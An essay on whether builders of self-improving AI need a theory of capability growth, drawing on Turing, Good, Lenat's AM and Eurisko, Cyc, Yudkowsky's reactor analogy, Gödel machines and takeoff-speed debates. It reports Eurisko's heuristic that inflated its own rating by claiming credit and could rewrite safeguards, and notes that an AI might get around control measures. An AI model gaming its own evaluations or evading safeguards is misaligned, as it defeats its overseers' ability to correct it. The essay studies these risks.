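# Do builders of self-improving AI need a theory of how capabilities grow?

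## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at the next round of building. It was a thought experiment for decades, but now describes part of the daily work at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its merged code, while people still chose which problems to work on. A system that designs its own successor without human help did not yet exist, and Anthropic did not think it inevitable.

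People who build self-improving AI could first try to work out a theory of what makes capabilities grow, how fast they grow and where they stop. Or they could change something, measure the result and keep whatever helps. Whether they need the theory depends a good deal on what "growth", "theory" and "need" mean, and writers on the subject use all three words loosely.

### A child machine and an explosion

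The case for trial goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that it would need at most about a thousand million binary digits of program and data. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write that in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

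Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. In his plan, an experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's design in place of heredity, changes to the design in place of mutation, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. So his method is trial and error, guided by understanding where it is available. He also expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

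Turing also came close to the idea of runaway growth. He compared minds to piles of uranium. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most minds are like the small pile, and an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not claim to have an argument either way.

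Fifteen years later the statistician Irving John Good supplied one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and argued in a few lines that it would start an "intelligence explosion". Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine.
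2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each machine in the series is better at designing than the one before, by enough that the improvements do not dwindle to nothing. (This is the assumption about growth.)
5. So machine intelligence rises far above the human level.

Good's text contains every step except the growth assumption, which he passed over with the word "unquestionably". Without that assumption, the argument shows only that some better machines would be built, after which progress might stop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even the repetition, with each machine building the next, is only implicit in Good's text.

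The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing step the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack it. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent. If that last series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21 percent, far short of an explosion. Chalmers also pointed out that a much weaker thesis would still support the argument. It need only hold for one type of system, over a limited number of steps, if those steps reach far enough.

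Good gave one number about growth, without deriving it. He thought it "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary human attainments were possible, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. The missed date does not refute his argument, but it suggests that the argument gives no way to work out a rate of growth.

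Good gave a mixed answer on whether builders need theory. He held that people had to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, to design the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected them to find the right settings for its artificial neural network by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment together. He declined to guess the principles behind later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design.

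### What is it that improves?

Today's AI systems can be changed in more ways than the popular picture of a program rewriting its own code suggests. Builders, or the system itself, can change the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. They can leave the weights alone and change the scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model), which many authors call a harness. Or they can change the research process that produces the next system, including the choice of experiments, the training data, the tests and the division of labour between people and machines. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list and adds the environment in which a system practises. It uses the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes.

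An improver can be a few lines of code or an entire laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across a scattered set of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term even more broadly, including cases where people do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic reserves it for a fully autonomous system. The broad sense suits a question about builders better, because builders face most of their choices long before full autonomy.

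The related term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and means an initial system designed to reach high capability by improving itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes a definition of seed AI as "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the core of the idea as growth in the capacity to improve rather than better performance on tasks, though the two are easily confused.

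Capability is what a system can do now, measured by the tasks it completes. Learning ability is how much capability it gains from a given amount of data, practice or computation. Improving ability is how well it produces changes that make it or its successor better.

A robot that learns to grasp objects shows the difference. In the example that Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use, the robot updates its grasping from failed attempts, and its capability rises. Suppose it also works out that its training data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes the way it collects data, and keeps that change for later training. Now it has altered the process that produces capability. Han and colleagues write this as a pair of equations, which in words are:

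- new learner = what the current improver makes of the old learner and its experience
- new improver = a revision of the old improver, in the light of the learner and its experience

Ordinary machine learning runs the first equation repeatedly with the same improver. The recursion begins when the revised improver from the second equation replaces the old one in the first. The revised improver may be no better than the old one, and a higher score for the robot doesn't show that it is, since the old improver might have raised the score just as much. Han and colleagues therefore propose a separate test that gives the old and new improvers identical copies of the learner and the same resources, then compares how good the two copies become. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the revised improver must revise itself again and produce a better improver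 than itself.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Systems A and B can each complete 100 tasks from a very large bank, and both get the same budget every round. A gains 20 tasks a round with a training procedure that never changes. B gains only 4 tasks in the first round, but it spends part of each round improving its own training procedure, so its gain doubles every round.

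| Tasks completed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| System B | 100 | 104 | 112 | 128 | 160 | 224 |

A and B start with equal capability, but A has five times B's learning ability, and B has the greater improving ability. By round 4, B is learning faster than A (32 tasks against 20) but still has the lower score, so a tester who looked only at scores would keep choosing A until B passed it. Real systems show an at least roughly similar pattern. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) cites earlier work on self-modifying agents which found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts the value of its descendants.

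### What would count as a theory?

B's scores in the first three rounds are 104, 112 and 128. These fit a gain that keeps doubling, which would take B to 224 in round 5. They fit equally well a gain that doubles up to round 3 and then stays at 16 tasks a round, which would leave B at 160, well behind A. Scoring those three rounds more carefully would not show which pattern will hold. Turing made a related point with a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

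A theory of capability dynamics describes how capability, the ability to learn and the ability to make improvements change over time. It identifies what drives the change and when the pattern would stop holding. Such theories can be stronger or weaker.

A fitted trend is at the weak end of what could count as a theory. For example, B's gain has doubled each round, so presumably it will double again. The best-known real trend is in the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model can complete with a given probability. Anthropic puts its doubling time at roughly four months, after an earlier trend of seven. Such a trend is very useful for planning, but nobody could have predicted the change of pace from the earlier data. A trend alone also leaves out what drives the growth, so it is a theory only in a loose sense.

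A law with named variables and conditions of failure is much more useful. For B, the law might be that the gain doubles as long as each round turns up kinds of failure that B has not yet trained on, and levels off when those run out. An observer at round 3 would then know to count the remaining kinds of failure. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for a theory that is "humble" in this way, explicit about the range outside which it breaks down. Ord holds models of intelligence explosions to a similar standard. Some of them have capability going to infinity on a particular date, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects that literally. Such a model can still be good if it fits a substantial stretch of the growth better than equally simple rivals do and explains why growth is speeding up.

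The strongest form of theory explains an empirical law by identifying the mechanism behind it. Boyle's law, one of the simple empirical laws that Simon and colleagues treat as examples to follow, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a fixed temperature. The motion of molecules explains why the law holds and why it fails when the gas gets dense. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation. Simon and colleagues think an explanation from first principles will come. They concede that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

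They study how a network learns from data. Even if they are right, a finished theory of that would cover capability and learning ability but would seem to leave improving ability mostly unexplained, because research also depends on which experiments people and agents choose to run and how long those experiments take.

### What would a builder need it for?

Simon and colleagues point out that working steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that inventors developed the aeroplane by trial and error before there was much aerodynamic theory. These seem like strong precedents for building self-improving AI without a theory of how capabilities grow, though how strong they are depends on what the theory is for.

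A builder might need a theory of how capabilities grow to start self-improvement. Turing's plan implies that no such theory is needed, and this has proved true of self-improvement in the wide sense, since AI is already speeding up AI development at companies that have no accepted theory. A seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, designed from the outset to understand itself, would be a harder test of that claim.

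Keeping the process going is a different matter. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews half a century of programs that were meant to learn and improve themselves but "ran out of steam" at a disappointingly low level. This record led many researchers to dismiss unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Today's loops may stall too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, lists three conditions for runaway improvement: models must keep producing better models, each improvement must be bigger than the last, and friction must not cancel the gains. It predicts that friction will prevent runaway improvement. A builder whose system has stalled would want to know which condition failed, but might well find out by trial and error.

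Another need is foresight, which means knowing where the process leads in time to do something about it. In its 2023 framework for assessing the risks of new models, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned that a burst of gains from a system improving itself "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". How much theory foresight requires depends heavily on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to the better one it helps to build. If each of B's rounds takes a year, its builders see a score of 160 and have a year to think before it reaches 224, so measurement may be all they need. If a round takes a day, the same measurements are nearly useless as a warning. Ord mentions restrictions such as speed limits on the growth of capability and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. Whoever sets those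 also needs some idea of what the next round could bring.

The steam engine is a precedent for starting without a theory. It says little about foresight, because no steam engine designed its successor overnight.

There are four views on this question. Some people think builders must understand how capabilities grow before they begin, because a system that changes how it improves itself will carry early mistakes into everything that follows. Others take the more practical view that measuring and testing are enough, as they have been for most of engineering. A third group doubts that theory or testing will be enough, arguing that the only way to find out what a growing system will be able to do is to let it grow. A fourth group thinks the question should be about societies of people and machines, because these are what become more intelligent, and single machines do so only as parts of them.

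These views differ mainly on questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether each capability depends on earlier ones. (People who call progress "cumulative" may mean accumulation, prerequisites, path dependence or inheritance between generations.) The second is whether a more capable system becomes better at making improvements, which researchers can now test on agents that modify themselves. The third is whether the gains compound or fade, on which rival growth equations imply different answers. The fourth is how far ahead anyone can trust a measured trend.

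## The view that builders must understand growth before they start

The designer of a seed AI specifies a first stage and a process that is supposed to produce the later ones, whereas the designer of an ordinary program specifies a finished product. People who hold the first of the four views think this changes what the designer has to know. Each stage must supply whatever the next one needs, such as the right concepts and enough skill to tell a good change from a bad one. A stage can score well and still lack one of these. The builder then has a good program that doesn't improve further, and can't tell why from the scores.

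*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes an early version of the problem from the mathematician John von Neumann, who was writing about machines that build machines. He held that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", and that above it each machine could build others more complex than itself. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, a builder whose system is below it can make changes for years, see every line of improvement die out, and still not know how far away the threshold is, so it would help to know what the threshold consists of and aim for it.

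The best historical evidence for this view comes from AM and Eurisko, two programs that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s and 1980s. Both began well and then stalled, and Lenat spent years working out why.

### AM and Eurisko

AM (Lenat, 1976) proposed mathematical ideas but could not prove them. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as equality and the union of sets, and no numbers. Each concept was like a form with about 25 blanks for examples, definitions, generalisations and so on, most of them empty. AM used about 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which blank to fill next and how to fill it. It kept a list of possible tasks, ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly took the top task and ran the relevant heuristics, which might fill in a blank, define a new concept or add more tasks to the list.

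*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) prints part of one run that shows how far this could go. AM had just defined the divisors of a number. It computed 26 examples, and then a heuristic about extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and made them a new concept. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, so AM took their square roots and got the numbers with two divisors again. That coincidence raised the rating of both concepts. The user then renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

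In a couple of hours AM defined about three hundred new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. It then became less productive, as its new concepts moved further from the starting ones and its 250 heuristics became less and less useful for exploring them. Lenat first thought this happened because AM could produce new concepts but no new heuristics to go with them, so it gained capability without getting better at improving.

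Eurisko was meant to solve this by treating heuristics as concepts too and letting them work on each other. But Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that at first the new heuristics were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. The problem was how the programs represented concepts. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and it made new concepts by editing that code. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Changing "set" to "list" throughout produces the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Blind edits like this often work because Lisp is close to mathematics, and many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of it. But a heuristic could take more than a page, and a blind edit to code that long usually breaks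 it. AM had slowed down for the same reason, since its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page.

Lenat solved this by splitting each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the edits became useful again. But Eurisko kept needing new kinds of parts to write them in, on average one for every seven heuristics it found.

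Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that representation, the form in which a program holds its ideas, plays a crucial and unique role in discovery. Much of AM's success came from a lucky fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics. Nobody noticed the fit while AM was doing well, and AM's own growth destroyed it. This is very close to what the first view predicts. Someone who measured AM's output before then would have seen good results without knowing what they depended on.

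Eurisko did have one famous success, designing the fleets that won a national tournament of Traveller, a war game with a trillion-credit budget and a long set of rules, in 1981 and 1982. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand. The program then ran simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into design rules. One rule was to choose nearly, but not quite, the most extreme option. Most entrants brought about 20 huge ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them small and slow with heavy armour. Eurisko also exploited loopholes. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit did no harm. After the organisers changed the rules for 1982, many of the specific designs were useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked, so what Eurisko had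 learned helped it learn more, at least within one game.

Lenat helped Eurisko by going through its results every 12 hours or so of machine time, throwing out heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 percent. The part of the design nearest to a seed AI fared worst. Lenat had written Eurisko's control code so that the program could modify it, but he reports that such changes "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

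Ken Haase, who reimplemented much of this work at MIT, found a more specific fault. His *Discovery Systems* (1987) argues that discovery halts unless the process that produced each new concept can also use it as raw material. He examined how AM arrived at numbers. AM had separate tests for whether two lists were equal and whether they were the same length. A heuristic called Canonize looked for a way to convert lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. It replaced every element with the same token, T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers", and arithmetic followed. But Canonize recognised only a few simple ways of sorting lists, and the rows of Ts had no inner structure for it to sort. It could therefore never work on its own products, and AM used it only once. No test of AM's mathematics at the time would have shown that Canonize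 could not build on AM's greatest advance.

All these explanations came after the event. Lenat admits that his argument is circular, because he used his conditions for successful discovery to explain the same programs he had drawn them from. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish what caused its successes and failures. Another problem for the first view is that Lenat found out what his programs lacked by building them and watching them stall, which did no damage. AM and Eurisko are good evidence that self-improvement can depend on conditions its builders have not noticed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have identified those conditions beforehand.

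### The knowledge threshold and Cyc

Lenat later came to think the deeper problem was how little his programs knew. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum compare AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They argue that a learner can only learn new things that relate to what it already knows, so a learner that knows very little has very little it can learn next. They call this a "Catch 22" because learning is the usual way to get knowledge, but it is slow without knowledge to build on.

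They turned the idea into a rough theory of growth with three ways of adding knowledge. People can enter it by hand, at a fairly constant rate. A program can learn by reading and talking, which is very slow at first but becomes efficient once the program understands language well. Or it can learn by discovery, which starts slowest of all and speeds up as knowledge accumulates. In this theory, builders should enter knowledge by hand until reading becomes faster, then let the program read until it reaches the limits of human knowledge, and after that rely on discovery. They judged that every program written by then, including AM and Eurisko, was so far below the threshold that its learning curve was nearly flat.

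Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that full common sense would take fewer than a million frames, or structured entries, and that these would require about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. Cyc, the project meant to do this, had begun in 1984. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years, ten times their estimate of the labour. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the breakthrough was near, but it never came. Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of logical reasons for each choice.

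Cyc is an awkward case for this view because its builders did what the view recommends. They had a theory of how learning ability grows, with stages, a threshold and numbers. The theory gave them reason to keep going and, for decades, no clear point at which to stop. A theory of growth can be wrong, and builders may be worse off with one than without one if they haven't specified what evidence would count against it.

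Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded Cyc as an experiment and never claimed to have settled the matter by reasoning alone. They thought that formal theory at such an early stage did harm: "Premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden." Some people cite AM and Eurisko as a lesson in the need for theory, but Lenat, who created both programs, believed in building things to see what happened.

### Did the early programs just need more computing power?

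A sceptic can reply that all these projects were too early. Eurisko's fleet designs took 1,300 hours on a personal workstation of the time, a tiny amount of computation by today's standards. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, conceded that for twenty years researchers in his field had lacked both the know-how to represent heuristics and "the necessary number of machine cycles". Perhaps AM would have kept going on a faster machine.

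Lenat and Feigenbaum considered this and rejected it. They had expected computing time to be Eurisko's limit, but found that the limit was lack of knowledge. Their account is not conclusive, since they were also arguing for Cyc, but there is a good reason to think that speed alone would not have saved AM. Suppose the share of edits that produce something useful halves with each line added to a definition. A computer a thousand times faster would allow only about ten more lines before the search was as slow as before. Canonize would not have benefited, because a faster machine would have reached the same dead end sooner.

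The objection is much stronger against Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program could not reach the threshold by learning, so people would have to enter the knowledge by hand. They made fun of colleagues who hoped for a simpler way, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among those hopes. Large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text have since learned much of the common knowledge that Cyc's staff were typing in. Lenat and Feigenbaum showed how much a reader must know with sentences such as "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", and today's language models easily work out who was flying. So Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right that a program needs broad knowledge and wrong about how it could get it. The people who found the better way had no theory of how capabilities would develop.

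This removes much of the historical case, though the point about dead ends remains. More data and computation can give a system more knowledge, but they do not guarantee that each improvement leaves it able to make another.

### Seed AI and the returns on thinking

In his early writings on seed AI, Yudkowsky tried to say what a system would need to keep improving. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he argued that the task was to build an AI that could understand and rewrite its own code, and leave the AI to reach a mature mind on its own. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), he described intelligence as layers, each depending on the ones below, from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. On this view, a system with one well-designed layer won't work as a mind if the others are underdeveloped. To improve itself, a system must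 also know what each piece of its code is for and how that purpose serves the whole.

Compilers show what happens without such knowledge. A compiler translates code into a form that a machine can run. Some compilers also make the code faster, and a programmer can run one of these on its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and that after a few more the gains would be zero. The compiler runs faster but is no better at finding ways to speed up code, so it soon runs out of things to change.

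By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved from designing a seed AI to modelling its growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what returns a system gets on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using the products of thinking to improve thinking. These products might be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He describes three positions using a single number, k, the return on each unit reinvested.

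If k is below one, progress dies out. Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so an AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself might gain only the logarithm of w. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work would yield a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the million and trying again would yield 6.000003, so progress would have almost stopped. If k is slightly above one, growth is steady, as it has been in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate. If k is far above one, growth is explosive. Yudkowsky argues for this last case by pointing out that evolution did not need exponentially longer to produce each advance in our ancestors' brains. Humans have also never been able to put the gains from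 agriculture or science into bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalent of a brain.

Each position rests on a different piece of history, and people can keep trading such examples without settling the question. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down the growth curve it assumed, and the smaller facts that would produce it, so that evidence could rule some of the curves out. This is the plainest statement of what the first view asks for. He hoped to learn whether self-improvement would fizzle or take off, but he did not expect anyone to calculate the date or exact course of an intelligence explosion.

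### Proof and education

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary method for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its builder knows about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for what counts as success. The second program searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

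The comparison with further search is the clever part. A rewrite that was merely an improvement would fail the test if waiting for a better one promised more. So, as long as the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it will have reason to regret on the knowledge it had. The price is enormous. Yampolskiy puts the Gödel machine among methods that work through possible programs by brute force, and judges that they are not feasible in practice. Some useful changes will also have no proof, and the machine can never make them. (A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the proofs and tests its changes instead.)

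Even if the design had unlimited computing power, its builder would not know how it would grow. The builder would know that every change would be an improvement by the machine's own measure, but not how many changes there would be, if any.

Bas Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber himself made a related objection in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They wrote that researchers studying self-improvement usually ask whether an agent can prove that a proposed change is good and safe. This skips the more important question of where a promising change comes from and how a system becomes able to judge one. A system that can check proofs but has no promising changes to check is stuck, as AM was after its first few hours.

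They proposed "experience-based AI" as an alternative. Such a system makes many small, tentative, reversible changes and keeps or drops them as evidence builds up. No single change needs a proof, because none matters much on its own. The system's development then depends largely on what it experiences and in what order. So the builders have to plan its education, and they need a way to test whether it has understood each lesson before it moves on. Their paper begins to sketch a theory of such tests.

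This argument puts a heavier burden on the teacher of a child machine than Turing expected. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that human teachers have a great advantage, because evolution has already fitted the newborn brain to learn the things most worth learning. The teacher of a machine can't count on that. Still, it seems that builders could develop a theory of education as they go, much as schools do, provided that early mistakes are small and reversible, as Steunebrink and his colleagues designed their system to ensure. The case for having the theory beforehand is strongest where mistakes cannot be undone.

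### The Chicago reactor

Lenat's program Eurisko produced an early, harmless example of a self-reinforcing mistake. One of the first heuristics it created quickly rose to a rating of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat studied it and found that whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He was able to do this because Eurisko was slow and weak, and he checked on it every morning. The builder of a fast and capable system might not have time to find and fix such a mistake.

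Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. The pile's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in it. When k is below one, every chain of reactions dies out, but stray neutrons keep starting new ones, so the number of neutrons settles at a steady level. That level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When k reaches one, the number no longer settles.

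Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Before adding the 57th, the team put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On December 2 they drew one rod out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes, until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. At that rate the count would double 14 times, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

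This was safe because a small share of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge late, which nobody could have learned from the rising curve. About 0.6 percent are delayed neutrons, released when the fragments of a split atom break down. The other 99.4 percent, the prompt neutrons, come straight from the splitting atom. In the final stage k was 1.0006 overall, but for the prompt neutrons alone it was only 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946. By themselves they would have died away, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons.

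At 0.06 percent growth per generation, the count takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means an average generation of about a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That implies a generation about a thousand times shorter, and the 14 doublings would have taken less than two seconds. If Fermi had not known this and had just added bricks to see what would happen, Yudkowsky writes, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

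The comparison is a powerful argument for theory first, but it has limits. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, and that the pile is just a simple process to begin with. The pile's behaviour depended on one number, k, and the equations connecting k to the growth of the reaction were short and already known. Nobody has such equations for AI, and without an agreed unit of capability, nobody can measure k. Yudkowsky also points out that if someone inserts a cadmium rod, the bricks will not rearrange themselves to get around it, but an AI pursuing a goal might well do the equivalent.

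The history is also weaker evidence for relying on theory alone than the story suggests. Fermi's team measured neutron counts as they built the pile and used theory to extrapolate from those counts to the critical point. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons by experiment in 1939, using uranium samples far too small to sustain a reaction.

The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons is the part of the comparison that carries over best. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can improve itself on short timescales without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. A factory, a long training run or a human review corresponds to the delayed neutrons. Builders who knew which steps in their loop were slow, and whether the loop would keep growing without them, would have the knowledge that mattered most in Chicago, even with no general theory of intelligence. They might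 get it as the physicists did, from experiments on loops too weak to run away. But they would then have to assume that a stronger loop follows the same rules. That assumption works for neutrons because each one behaves the same way however many others there are, but it may not hold for a system that rewrites its own improver.

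## The view that measuring and testing are enough

Fermi had an equation for his pile, but most inventors have had nothing like it, and many succeeded anyway. People who think measuring and testing are enough expect builders of self-improving AI to work without one too, and to slow down if the measurements look worrying. They don't object to theory, but they expect it to arrive late, as it often has, and see no reason to wait for it.

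### Evolution and the steam engine

Natural selection is the extreme case of building without understanding. It produced brains that can do calculus through nothing but random variation and differences in survival. So intelligence can arise without anyone knowing how. Unlike natural selection, AI builders can also copy a good design exactly, undo a bad change, borrow an idea from an unrelated design and test the result the same day.

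The example doesn't show how likely such a search is to succeed, because only a planet where it succeeded would have people to discuss it. The search also took more than three billion years. Its result should worry anyone who cares what a blind search produces, because natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced a very capable species whose goals match that criterion only loosely, as the invention of contraception shows.

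Steam engines are a closer precedent, because people built them on purpose. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how heat produces work in 1824, and physicists did not firmly establish thermodynamics until about 1850. Meanwhile, engineers improved the engine by measuring its performance. From 1811, mine managers in Cornwall circulated monthly reports on how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Anyone could see which designs did best and copy them, and average performance roughly tripled in about thirty years.

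The reports could not show how far engines could improve, whereas Carnot's theory implied that the temperatures between which an engine works determine the largest share of heat it can turn into work. Trial and error was also dangerous. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than two thousand people before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. Testing often makes a technology safe after a series of accidents like these, and it works as long as no single accident is bad enough to end the process.

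### Search in place of understanding

AI has a similar history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of research that general methods which make use of more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to put in by hand, which is what projects like Cyc attempted. He argued that builders should put in only the methods by which a system can find that complexity for itself.

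Jeff Clune, another computer scientist, took this further in 2019 with a proposal for "AI-generating algorithms". The usual plan, as he described it, is for researchers to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then work out how to fit them together. Clune wanted to automate all of this through search. One search would look for network designs, another for learning methods, and a third would keep inventing new environments to learn in. He argued that this could work because evolution had already produced intelligence once. The approach would need a huge amount of computation, and its builders might not understand the systems it produced.

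Current practice lies between the two plans. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart.

All this is good evidence that builders can do without a theory of what minds contain, but much weaker evidence that they can do without a theory of how capabilities grow, because Sutton's argument depends on one. He expects general methods to work best because the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. He concedes that if the available computation stayed constant, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. So a builder who follows Sutton accepts a modest theory of how capabilities grow, and scaling laws later quantified part of it.

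### Will a good improver come before a great one?

Learning by trial is safe only if the trials give some warning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that they will. It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as useful and many people are trying, somebody will make it first. So someone will build an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI, and then one that is good at it, before anyone builds one that is great at it. These weaker systems will already be speeding up research and changing the economy, and builders will have had practice with them by the time the strong one arrives.

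Christiano made the claim testable by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. At the roughly normal rate of 3 percent, doubling takes 23 years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long debate with Yudkowsky, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

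Yudkowsky does not dispute that a weaker system will come before the stronger one. He points out that there was an almost critical nuclear pile in Chicago an hour before there was a critical one. But Christiano's argument also depends on the premise that the weaker system comes early enough, and is similar enough to the stronger one, for people to learn what they need to know from it. That premise could be false in several ways.

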